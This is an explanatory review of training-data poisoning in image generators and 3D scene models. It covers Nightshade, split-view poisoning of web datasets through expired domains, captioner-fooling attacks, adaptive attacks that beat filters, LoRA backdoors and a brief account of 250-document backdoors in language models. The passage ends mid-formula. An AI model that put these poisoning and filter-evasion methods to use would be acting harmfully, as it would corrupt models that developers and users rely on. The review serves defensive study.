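# Training-data poisoning in image generators and 3D scene models: stealth, detection and defences

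## How image generators and 3D scene models learn, and how their data can be poisoned

Training-data poisoning means altering the examples a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model fails in a way the attacker chose. Image generators and 3D scene models are both vulnerable. An image generator produces a new picture from a written description. A 3D scene model turns photographs of a place into a scene that a viewer can look at from positions where no camera stood. The two give an attacker different opportunities because their training data differ. A large generator learns from hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures, almost none of which a person has checked, while a scene model typically learns from a few dozen to a few hundred photographs of one place.

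### Learning to remove noise

Many image generators are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the training recipe in the simple form that later systems build on. Take a clean training image x, draw random noise ε of the same size, pick a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, and mix the two:

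noisy image = a·x + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

The step sets the mixture. At low t the picture is barely grainy, and at t = 1,000 almost nothing of it remains. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and returns a guess, ε̂, at the noise. Training then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared error

loss = ‖ε − ε̂(noisy image, t)‖²

averaged over many images, steps and draws of noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards, each time subtracting part of the predicted noise and, except at the very end, adding back a little fresh noise.

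The squared error explains much of why poisoning works. Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The guess with the lowest expected error is the average of the noise over all of them, weighted by how common each is in the training set. The network learns what a dog looks like only from that set, so if an attacker shifts the examples of dogs, the average shifts too.

The models of Ho and colleagues produced images without a written prompt. A text-to-image model uses the same loss but also takes the caption as input, after a separate network has turned the words into numbers. Because the caption helps the network predict the noise, the network learns to rely on it, which lets a user steer the result with words. Adding captions also means an attacker can tamper with the picture, the caption, or the match between them.

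Most people who want a generator to produce a particular style or subject fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on a small set of images. DreamBooth, a widely used fine-tuning method, needs very few. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), DreamBooth training on a single logo image was enough for the generator FLUX to produce varied pictures containing that logo. Users often save the result as a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes the behaviour of a larger model, and trade these files on sharing sites. An attacker needs only a few images to poison a large share of a small training set. Ten bad pictures are one in a hundred million of a billion-image collection, but one in ten of a hundred-image fine-tuning set.

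### From photographs to a 3D scene

*Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) divides the reconstruction pipeline into four stages: the photographs, the geometry recovered from them, the fitting, and the final model. The geometry comes from structure-from-motion, in which software finds the same distinctive points (the corner of a window, say) in overlapping photographs. It then works out where each camera stood and where the points lie in space, producing a list of camera positions and a sparse cloud of points. Fitting repeats three steps thousands of times: render the current scene from one of those camera positions, compare the result with the real photograph taken there, and adjust the scene to reduce the difference.

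Two designs dominate the research on poisoning, and they store the scene in different ways. The older is the neural radiance field, or NeRF, which Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, introduced. A NeRF holds the scene in the weights of a neural network. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns how dense the matter is at that point and what colour it shows in that direction. To colour one pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera through the scene, samples points along it, and adds up their colours:

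pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ·αᵢ·cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at sample i, αᵢ is its opacity, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. The loss is the squared difference between rendered and photographed pixels (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *IPA-NeRF*). The number of weights in the network does not depend on the photographs.

3D Gaussian Splatting (3DGS), described in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023), uses no neural network. It represents a scene as a cloud of soft-edged, semi-transparent ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a position, a shape, an opacity, and a colour that may change with viewing direction. The blending formula is the same as for NeRF, but the loss is slightly different, with 80% of the weight on absolute pixel difference and 20% on structural similarity. A larger difference is that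 the number of Gaussians changes during fitting, under a set of rules called adaptive density control.

Fitting begins with one Gaussian at each point from structure-from-motion. Every 100 iterations, the program checks the gradient of the loss with respect to each Gaussian's position in the image, since a large gradient usually marks a region that the model still renders badly. The program clones small Gaussians with large gradients to cover the missing detail, and replaces each large one with two smaller ones. It also deletes Gaussians that have become almost transparent. Every 3,000 iterations, it sets all opacities close to zero. *Counting Contributions, Not Views* (2026) explains that important Gaussians recover quickly after such a reset, while stray ones in empty space stay nearly transparent and are removed at the next deletion. The program stops adding and removing Gaussians halfway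 through training.

The photographs therefore determine how big the model gets. In one test on synthetic objects, Kerbl and colleagues started with 100,000 randomly placed Gaussians. The rules quickly cut these to between 6,000 and 10,000, and the finished models had 200,000 to 500,000. Real scenes needed one to five million. On a standard set of real scenes, the finished 3DGS models averaged 734 megabytes, compared with 8.6 megabytes for the best NeRF variant of the time. However, the NeRF took 48 hours to train, while 3DGS took about 40 minutes.

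Kerbl and colleagues thought their rules gave "overall good control" of the number of Gaussians. *Revising Densification in Gaussian Splatting* (2024) disputes this, noting that the rules don't directly limit the total, so abnormal growth can exhaust a machine's memory. *Unified Loss-Aware Density Control for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) proposes a fix for rules that still pile up Gaussians where the scene does not need them. The rules work tolerably on ordinary photographs, but they don't guarantee control when somebody has prepared the photographs to provoke growth.

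NeRF and 3DGS learn each scene from scratch, so a bad photograph affects only the scene it belongs to. Feed-forward 3D models learn once from many scenes, then turn a few photographs of a new place into 3D in a single pass. Damage to their weights can therefore affect every scene later made with them.

### Why one bad photograph tends to fail

Suppose an attacker pastes a chair into one of a hundred photographs of an empty room. To match that photograph, the fitting would have to put something opaque where the chair appears to stand. But photographs from other cameras show bare floor in the same spot. Adding the chair would reduce the loss on one photograph and increase it on all of these others, so the fitting tends to leave the chair out or reduce it to a faint smear.

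This depends on a restriction in how the models describe matter. In a NeRF, density cannot vary with viewing direction, which forces the views to agree, according to a later survey also titled *NeRF* (2022). In 3DGS, each Gaussian's opacity is likewise a single number, the same from every direction.

Colour is under no such restriction, so a scene with the wrong shape can still reproduce the training photographs if its colours change with viewing direction in just the right way. *NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020) calls this the shape-radiance ambiguity. The paper analyses why NeRF mostly avoids such solutions in practice, which does not mean it cannot reach them. Similarly, if only one camera sees a patch of space, no other photograph constrains what the fitting puts there. Kerbl and colleagues encountered a harmless version of this problem, in which stray Gaussians collect close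 to the input cameras. The periodic opacity reset is partly meant to remove them.

Views therefore tend strongly to agree, with known exceptions. Published attacks are consistent with this. When Jiang and colleagues forced a false image into one viewpoint of a NeRF, the neighbouring viewpoints changed too, and they had to add a penalty to keep those steady. *StealthAttack* (2025) reports that earlier methods left faint or inconsistent objects even in the views they targeted.

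### What the attacker controls, and what the attacker wants

Papers use "poisoning" for attacks that require very different amounts of access. Three threat models, or descriptions of what the attacker knows and controls, cover most of the research.

The weakest attacker controls only some of the data. *Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a customer of a commercial 3D service who uploads doctored photographs but doesn't change the camera positions or control what the service does next. Similarly, artists who use Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to mislead text-to-image models, can only publish their pictures and hope that someone trains on them.

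An attacker who controls training can do more than one who only supplies data, but the two are easy to confuse. The attack by Jiang and colleagues requires control of training, although they describe it as small perturbations "solely to the training set" and it does perturb only the images. It repeatedly pauses training, copies the partly trained network, pushes the copy towards the false image, renders new training pictures from the copy with changes kept within a fixed limit, and then resumes training on those pictures.

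In the remaining case, the attacker releases finished weights, so the victim never sees the training data and cannot check it. *Customization under Fire* (2026) tests this with poisoned LoRA files. To test the defences of Civitai, a site where users share such files, the researchers uploaded malicious ones under a private setting. Separately, a harmless LoRA they posted easily gained more than 100 downloads. Raising a scale factor in the attack from 0.5 to 0.7 lifted its success at producing bloody images from 8% to 56%, but worsened FID, a standard measure of how far one collection of images lies from another, from 121 to 135. Bui-Huynh and colleagues also count direct edits to a finished 3D model as poisoning. Such edits change no training data, but a defender holding a suspicious model faces much the same problem.

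An attacker's aim doesn't depend on their level of access. Some attackers want to corrupt one chosen output and leave the rest alone, often through a backdoor, which is a learned rule that produces the attacker's output when a trigger is present and normal output otherwise. The trigger may be a word, a pattern in an image or, in a 3D scene, a camera position. Jiang and colleagues changed how a stop sign in a road scene looked from one position (the target view) while keeping it intact from the others (the innocent views). Other attackers want to degrade all of the model's output. An earlier attack on NeRF, which Jiang and colleagues discuss, warps the pixels of the training images so that reconstruction fails outright. Others want to waste computing resources. Poison-splat, for example, increases the memory and time that 3DGS needs.

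How much an attacker gains from concealment depends on the attack's aim. Anyone who looks at a ruined scene can see the damage, though not which photographs caused it. A backdoor can go unnoticed until someone happens on the trigger.

### Invisible is not the same as undetectable

Whether people can see a change to an image is a separate question from whether a defender can detect it. If someone brightens one pixel of a photograph by a single level out of 256, no person will notice. But anyone who holds a cryptographic hash of the original file, a short code that changes completely if any bit of the file does, can tell that the file has changed. If an attacker instead replaces a picture of a terrier with a different, equally ordinary picture of a terrier, anyone who sees both will notice the swap, but a defender who has only the new picture may have no test that would flag it.

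Detection is therefore always relative to a test and to what the defender has to compare against. These are the usual measures of stealth and detection:

| Measure | What it gives | How to read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison rate | Share of training examples the attacker has altered | A low rate needs less access |
| Perturbation budget | Largest change allowed to an image, per pixel or on a scale of visible difference | A small budget is harder to see and usually weakens the attack |
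| Attack success rate | Share of trials in which the attacker's intended output appears | Higher favours the attacker |
| PSNR | Pixel agreement between two images, in decibels | Higher is closer |
| SSIM | Agreement in local structure between two images | 1 means identical |
| LPIPS | Difference between two images according to a trained network | Lower is more alike |
| AUROC | Chance that a detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one | 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect |
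| FPR@95 | Share of clean items wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of poisoned ones | Lower is better |

PSNR is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the squared brightness range divided by the mean squared error. It is 20 decibels if every pixel is off by a tenth of the range, and 40 if every pixel is off by a hundredth. In tests by Kerbl and colleagues, unpoisoned 3DGS models averaged between 23 and 29 decibels on photographs held back from the fitting, depending on the set of real scenes, so a difference of a few decibels matters. In attacks on 3D scenes, the meaning of a high PSNR also depends on the comparison image. At the target view, researchers compare the render with the picture the attacker wanted, so a high PSNR means the attack worked. At innocent views, they compare it with the true scene, so a high PSNR means the attack stayed hidden.

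Detection scores need similar care, because a low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms on a large dataset. A detector with an FPR@95 of 5% wrongly flags 5% of clean images when set to catch 95% of poisoned ones. On 400 million images of which 0.01% are poisoned, it would catch 38,000 of the 40,000 poisoned images but also flag about 20 million clean ones. The same detector would be quite usable on a few hundred photographs of one room.

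### Getting poisoned pictures into web-scale datasets

For years, most of this research assumed that an attacker could get altered pictures into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found an inexpensive way to do this by exploiting how large image collections are distributed. LAION, a German non-profit, built the best known of these collections. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), its LAION-5B set pairs 5.86 billion image links with the text descriptions attached to them in web pages saved by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone training on it has to download each one from wherever its link now leads.

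Anyone can buy a domain name that expires because its owner stopped paying. The buyer can then serve any picture to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address. In LAION-400M, an earlier set of about 400 million image-text pairs, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the set, about 40,000 images, cost at most $60 a year, and $1,000 bought control of at least 0.05%. Even a new dataset could be vulnerable. COYO-700M, a similar collection, took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it.

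People were also still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test whether controlling the images on purchased domains is enough to poison a model, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M. They kept the original captions, which the buyer of a domain cannot change. They then trained a model that matches images to text. In 60% of trials, it assigned a chosen picture to the wrong category. In a second experiment, a safety filter wrongly flagged a chosen picture more than 90% of the time. The work shows that an attacker can gain access to training data and that very few images are enough to cause one kind of damage. Neither model generates images, however, so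 the experiments don't show how many pictures it takes to change what a generator draws.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. For LAION-400M, however, they no longer had the original files and could only check whether a picture's content had shifted noticeably, so they could have missed a faint perturbation.

Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool has added an option to check them. LAION (2024) computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 in response to the study. It withdrew the dataset that December, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it, and in August 2024 released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion links, none of them new. Checking the hashes protects users from swapped images, provided the original images were sound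 when they were hashed.

However, checking hashes can also discard many good images. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes because sites had resized or re-encoded the rest. If all those changes were harmless, the check discards 62% of the good images still online. A looser hash that tolerates small edits would keep more of them, but attackers can craft images to fool it. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared did not include hashes.

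It is hard to say how much this route still matters for current commercial generators, because developers have grown wary of disclosing their training data, as *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* notes. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes poisoning of web-scale data as "increasingly practical", but it relies on the same expired-domain work and so adds little independent evidence.

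*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides newer measurements for text. It estimates the probability that a comment planted on a random web page ends up in a language model's training set. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the comments inserted in simulation survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, which gives an overall probability of about 0.13%. Earlier work had found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. At this rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place that many, which is feasible with automated posting.

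Deliberate contamination has also reached web archives. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI run on websites to trap crawlers or feed them false text and code. They found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION drew its links, and one page in FineWeb, a published training set for language models. The amount is tiny, and all of it is text or code. However, in the Reddit communities they studied, the actions people discussed against crawling and training data mainly involved altering images.

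## Nightshade: corrupting one concept in a text-to-image model

Artists use Nightshade, a free tool, to alter their pictures so that they mislead text-to-image models. The tool can corrupt a single concept. For example, a model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may produce a cat when asked for a dog. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack behind the tool. The attacker needs only a copy of some open-source generator to prepare the pictures and a way to get a small number of them, with captions, into the training set. The attack uses no trigger, so the damage appears whenever somebody types an ordinary word such as "dog".

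### Few pictures of any one thing

Older research suggested that large generators were safe from poisoning. Attacks on image classifiers typically had to poison at least 5% of the training set to plant a backdoor and 20% to degrade the model in general, and one backdoor attack on diffusion models had to poison half. Even 1% of a billion images is ten million. Shan and colleagues argue that to change what a model draws for "dog", an attacker has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs and closely related things, not the whole dataset. Any one concept has few examples relative to the full training set, a property they call concept sparsity.

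The Nightshade researchers measured how often individual concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million captioned images, treating every noun in the captions as a concept. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images. When the researchers also counted captions with related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", more than 92% of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2% of the images. They identified related words using CLIP, a widely used model that places texts and images in a common space where similar meanings lie close together. The table gives their figures for five words often used in prompts for the image generator Midjourney, with the image counts calculated from the 600 million total.

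| Word | Images with the word in the caption | Share of dataset | Share including related words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| night | 1,320,000 | 0.22% | 1.69% |
| dragon | 294,000 | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| fantasy | 240,000 | 0.040% | 0.047% |
| anime | 162,000 | 0.027% | 0.036% |
| alien | 52,000 | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

The paper's abstract gives the number of samples per concept as "on the order of thousands". That figure fits the smaller training sets used in the experiments, but it is too low by a factor of ten or more for common words in the full dataset. This difference affects how far the results generalize.

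### Wrong captions

The simple version of the attack pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Shan and colleagues tested it on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images. They took the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, which were already trained on hundreds of millions of images, and trained them further on 100,000 new ones. They targeted 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. A CLIP-based classifier and human participants judged whether the poisoned models' images still matched the prompts.

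The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean training images related to each target. With 500 mismatched pairs added, the attack succeeded 77% of the time when measured with CLIP and 82% when judged by people. With 1,000 pairs, the figures were 92% and 98%. The three pretrained models had been trained on far more clean images, about 986,000 per concept, but were only slightly harder to corrupt. The attack succeeded 85% of the time with 750 pairs and more than 90% with 1,000.

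A thousand pictures is still a lot for one person to get into a dataset. The attack is also easy to detect, because anyone who checks whether captions match their pictures will find most of the poisoned pictures.

### Right caption, wrong features

Nightshade itself leaves the caption true. The attacker starts with a real picture of a dog, x, and has a generator draw "a photo of a cat". A program then searches for a small change, δ, to the dog picture:

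minimise D( F(x + δ), F(cat picture) ), subject to LPIPS(x + δ, x) < 0.07

F is the generator's feature extractor, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers that the rest of the model trains on. D is the distance between two such lists. The LPIPS limit is the perturbation budget, so a person still sees a dog. The caption is still "dog", but the model learns from numbers that resemble those of a cat.

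These pictures also affect the model more strongly than pictures of cats with wrong captions. Ordinary pictures of cats differ in pose, background and style, and their captions differ too, so their effects partly cancel out. Nightshade steers every poisoned picture towards a typical, generated picture of a cat, so the effects add up.

The attack succeeded 70–80% of the time across the four models with 50 optimised samples, and more than 84% of the time with 200. Even among images that showed the right concept, participants rated only 40% as usable after 25 poisoned samples and 20% after 50.

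The strength of this result depends on how many clean images of the same concept are in the training data. About 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic captions mention dogs. If the same share holds in an update of 100,000 images, the update contains about 100 clean dog pictures, so 100 poisoned ones would make up half of its dog pictures. Even so, few pictures were needed to overwrite what the model had learned from nearly a million earlier ones. But the result is stronger evidence about updates to an existing model than about training a new one on billions of images.

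### Spread to other words

The damage spreads to related words because they lie close together inside the model. When Shan and colleagues added 100 poisoned samples to the data used to update SDXL, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on the targeted concept, 76% on its closest neighbours and 5% on distant ones. Poisoning "fantasy art" also corrupted "dragon" and the name of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan. This means a user can't avoid the attack by choosing a synonym. But the spread also makes the attack harder to hide, because more users run into the fault. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025), from a separate group, reports the same problem in an attack that makes harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" produce unsafe images.

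Poisoning many concepts at once does more damage. After attacks on 250 concepts, SDXL's average CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.33 to 0.24. At 500 concepts it was 0.21, close to the 0.20 for pure noise.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, try to explain this collapse, which they call implosion. They define a quantity called alignment difficulty, which measures how hard it is to learn the pairing of captions and images in a dataset:

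difficulty = α × feature mismatch + (1 − α) × structure mismatch

Feature mismatch measures how poorly images fit their own captions. Structure mismatch measures how much the similarities among the images differ from those among the captions. The group mostly sets α to 0.8. If 40 images in 50,000 are poisoned and all concern one concept, the difficulty rises by less than about 0.001, so the model can learn the false pairing as easily as a true one. The group proves that, when concepts are well separated to begin with, the poison can be arranged so that the difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. Finally, the group conjectures that beyond some point the model can no longer fit all the contradictory pairings and instead produces averages of unrelated images, which don't resemble anything recognisable. The theory does not establish where that point lies.

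The experiments fit this account. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisoned samples per poisoned concept. They then counted the images that matched the prompt and passed a visual quality test.

| Poisoned concepts | Poison rate | Usable images, wrong captions | Usable images, Nightshade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 58% | 66% |
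| 250 | 20% | 42% | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 36% | 47% |

Poisoning 500 concepts through wrong captions degraded the images for unpoisoned words about as much as for poisoned ones. The share of images matching their prompts fell from 90% to 34% for unpoisoned words and to 37% for poisoned ones. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 did worse in some of these tests, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 often produced a single block of colour.

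An attacker who poisons 500 concepts with 40 samples each supplies two fifths of the fine-tuning data, as the second column of the table shows. The paper calls this a "very weak" poisoning scenario because each concept gets so few samples, but that is hard to accept when the total share is so large. Implosion is a real danger for a small company that fine-tunes on a modest set of scraped images, but these experiments don't show that artists could cause it in a model trained on billions of images. A developer who notices the collapse can also go back to a version saved before the attack, which Ding and colleagues consider the practical remedy.

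### What concealment costs

In the same table, Nightshade's disguised images do less damage than wrong captions at every poison rate. Poisoning about 250 concepts with disguised images does as much damage as poisoning 100 with wrong captions. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that Nightshade needs far fewer samples than the simple attack. The likely explanation is that Ding and colleagues generated their mismatched pictures from the same plain prompt each time, which removes most of the variation that weakens ordinary mislabelled pictures. If so, much of Nightshade's potency comes from its uniform targets, and the disguise weakens the attack somewhat.

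The Nightshade paper keeps its perturbation budget at 0.07 throughout, so it doesn't show how much strength the attack would lose with a fainter perturbation. Related attacks give some idea. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, used perturbations to make captioning models describe pictures wrongly. When they lowered the limit from 16 brightness levels out of 255 to 2, a score for how well the false captions fitted their intended subject dropped from 0.96 to 0.60. Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, hid faint logos in pictures. Doubling the logos' strength from 5 to 10 levels cut the share that volunteers missed from 70–88% to 30–67%, depending on the logo.

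Using fewer samples also makes the attack less successful, as the drop from 200 to 50 samples shows, but an attacker loses relatively little by staying at the low end.

Nightshade's changes to a picture can pass human inspection and still form a regular pattern. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) examined images treated with Nightshade and with Glaze, the same laboratory's tool for protecting an artist's style from imitation. Unlike random noise, the perturbations followed the content of each picture and concentrated along its dominant spatial frequencies. Applying both tools in succession made the pattern easier to detect. LightShed, a detector covered in the next section, relies on this regularity.

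### How the number grows with clean data

Shan and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data related to the target. The number of poisoned samples needed for 90% success rose in proportion, staying at about 2% of the number of clean images. The model trained from scratch had 2,260 related images per concept, so it would take about 45 poisoned samples.

If the same rule held for a new model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 5,600 poisoned pictures for "fantasy" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait", which has many related words. Nobody has tested the rule anywhere near this range, so these numbers are only a rough guide. A community of artists could supply thousands of pictures, and so could someone who bought expired domains, as Carlini and colleagues did, but supplying hundreds of thousands would be much harder.

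Language models seem to behave differently. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the larger ones trained on proportionally more clean text. The 250 documents mentioned earlier were enough for a backdoor at every size, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A plausible reason is that few or no clean examples contain the unusual trigger phrase, so little in the training data counteracts the poison, whereas every correctly labelled picture of a dog counteracts the poisoned ones. If that is right, we can infer little about Nightshade from the result for language models.

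No one appears to have published a test of how the required number grows for current image generators. The newest model in these studies is FLUX, from August 2024, which Wu and colleagues attacked through its captions and with a fixed amount of clean data. They write that disguised images prepared for one generator are likely to have little effect on others. Shan and colleagues had reported that such images strongly affect other models too, and the two papers share four authors. The disagreement matters because a real attacker doesn't know which model will train on the images.

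### Four filters

Shan and colleagues tested their attack against four defences, with 300 poisoned samples per concept.

A trainer can discard examples on which a clean model makes unusually large errors. At a false-positive rate of 10%, this filter caught 47% of the poisoned samples. The remaining 159 were more than enough for the attack, and its success fell by less than 5%. The filter also discards unusual but unpoisoned images, which models need to handle rare requests.

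Checking whether the caption fits the picture caught 89% of the simple attack's mismatched pairs at the same false-positive rate, but only 47% of Nightshade's pairs, and it reduced Nightshade's success by less than 4%. The perturbation changes the features that the generator uses but has limited effect on those used by the matching model, so that model still matches most of the pictures to "dog". A matching model built on the generator's own features might do better, but the researchers left that for later work.

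A trainer could also watch for concepts that suddenly become more common, but ordinary sampling produces large swings in frequency. When the group drew two random samples of 500,000 images from LAION-5B, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. The poison usually caused a smaller change than that.

Finally, the group replaced all the captions with new ones written by a captioning model. The captioner usually described what the poisoned pictures appeared to show, which restored the pairing of image and text that the attack needs. Its success fell by less than 6%.

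### Fooling the captioner

This last defence has since become normal practice for other reasons. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 text-to-image models, ten of which had documented training data. Every documented model since DALL-E 3 in 2023 was trained on captions written by a vision-language model, a network that takes an image and produces text about it. Such captions are longer and more accurate than the text on web pages. They also defeat the simple poisoning attack, because the captioning model replaces the false caption "dog" on a picture of a cat with a correct one.

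However, captioners also give an attacker a new target. Wu and colleagues perturb a picture of a statue, for example, until the captioner's image features resemble those of a cat. The picture still shows a statue, but the captioner describes a cat, so the trainer's own software produces the mismatched pair. With changes limited to 16 brightness levels per pixel, this worked on about 72% of pictures from one dataset and 91% from another, across three open-source captioners.

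The group fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs while attacking 25 concepts at once. An image counted as a failure if a classifier did not recognise it as the requested concept, whether or not it showed the attacker's choice. A clean model failed 9% of the time. The failure rate rose to 58% with 25 poisoned pictures per concept, 82% with 50, and 95% with 125. The same attack reached 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX. At 125 pictures per concept, though, a quarter of the fine-tuning set was poisoned. A more demanding test trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on 500,000 pairs, 2.5% of them poisoned, and produced a failure rate of 97%.

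Simple defences worked until the attacker prepared for them. The group's adaptive attack, redesigned with knowledge of the defences, simulated JPEG compression and made each picture match its false caption more closely.

| Defence | Basic attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression before captioning | 0% of pictures miscaptioned | 89% |
| Blurring before captioning | 11% miscaptioned | 42% |
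| Adding noise before captioning | 26% miscaptioned | 63% |
| Removing pairs whose caption fits badly | 100% of poison removed | 6% |

The last row gives results at a false-positive rate of 5%. At the same rate, a filter for large training errors removed 45% of the basic attack's poison, a filter for ugly images removed 6%, and a filter for poor captions removed 1%.

DiffPure, a more compute-intensive defence, adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. It cut successful miscaptioning by the adaptive attack to 1.7%. But it also blurred detail, and the captions became so much worse that a trainer applying the usual quality threshold would discard more than a quarter of the dataset. Cleaning 50,000 images took over 26 days on one graphics card. Choosing at random among captions from three different models took less computation, but the attack still succeeded 60% of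 the time.

An attacker also doesn't need a copy of the captioner. The group optimised pictures against eight open-source image models at once, and 42% of them fooled Microsoft's commercial captioner and 45% fooled Google's. An attacker can pay for a few captions to check which pictures work, then publish only those. Models fine-tuned on the pictures that fooled Microsoft's captioner failed on 82% of images, and models fine-tuned on those that fooled Google's failed on 73%. The group told both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

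Image-captioning models are still easy to fool. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) made a model produce chosen captions 94–96% of the time by changing 7 of the 577 patches the model divides an image into. The same changes work on any picture, so an attacker would not have to optimise them for each one.

### Poisoning as protection

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way for artists to defend their work. Artists can use opt-out lists or instructions to web crawlers to ask companies not to train on their work, but they can't enforce the request or check whether a company has honoured it. Poisoned pictures give companies a reason to honour it. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, compares using the tool to putting hot sauce in a lunch that somebody keeps stealing from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. People downloaded the tool more than 250,000 times in the first five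 days.

On this view, the tool can succeed without breaking a model if it makes scraping without permission more expensive than paying for a licence. The group argues that even a perfect detector would serve the artists' purpose if companies used it to leave the poisoned pictures out of training.

A lone artist gains little from using Nightshade. A single portfolio is unlikely to contain enough pictures of one concept to change a large model, so the threat depends on many people poisoning the same concepts. Nightshade also does not stop anyone from imitating the artist who uses it, which is what Glaze is for. A poisoned base model fails for everyone who uses it, including people who had no say in how the company collected its data, and it fails on related words that the artist never meant to affect. Because the methods are public, people with no artwork to protect can use them too.

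These objections apply more strongly to the campaigns of 2026. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement to make AI systems less useful by feeding them false or corrupted material, and warned of a "huge risk of collateral damage". The case for Nightshade is not a case for these campaigns. An artist who uses Nightshade alters their own pictures, and a company can avoid the poison by leaving those pictures alone. Companies have no similar way to avoid false information spread to make chatbots unreliable, and people who read it on the web may believe it too.

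The argument that detection helps artists also has a technical problem, because it assumes that a company will discard the poisoned pictures it finds. If the company can remove the perturbation instead, it can train on the cleaned pictures and the artist loses that protection. When Nightshade appeared, Keegan (2023) asked in *Meet Nightshade* whether it would start an arms race between artists and AI developers.

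## LightShed and Safe-Zone Training: finding and removing perturbations in training images

A trainer who can detect poisoned pictures but not repair them has to leave them out, which Shan and colleagues would count as a success for the artist. Removing the perturbation, which researchers call purification, makes the pictures usable. LightShed detects perturbations and then subtracts them. Safe-Zone Training changes how the model learns so that perturbations have less effect, without trying to detect them. Papers on the subject often cast the artist as the defender and the trainer as the attacker, because the same software can protect a model from sabotage and strip an artist's protection.

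### Learning from a public tool

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that anyone can download Nightshade and Glaze. A trainer can run one of these tools on ten thousand ordinary pictures to get ten thousand pairs of original and perturbed images. Training a model to predict the perturbation from these pairs is routine machine learning, and easier than searching for a faint signal of unknown shape.

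The network can predict the perturbation even in a picture it has never seen, because one program computes every perturbation in the same way. Nightshade always pulls a picture's features towards those of a typical generated image. Foerster said in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* that the result "looks different from image to image, obviously, but it's still the same process". The Glaze team withholds its source code to make adaptive attacks harder, but someone training such a network needs only the finished program to produce pairs of clean and perturbed images.

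Martin and colleagues describe how LightShed works. Its core is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds something from the compressed version. Most autoencoders rebuild the input itself. This one learns to discard the content of the picture and rebuild only the perturbation, giving an estimate δ̂. LightShed then measures how much variety the estimate contains, using Shannon entropy:

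H(δ̂) = −Σ pₖ·log₂ pₖ

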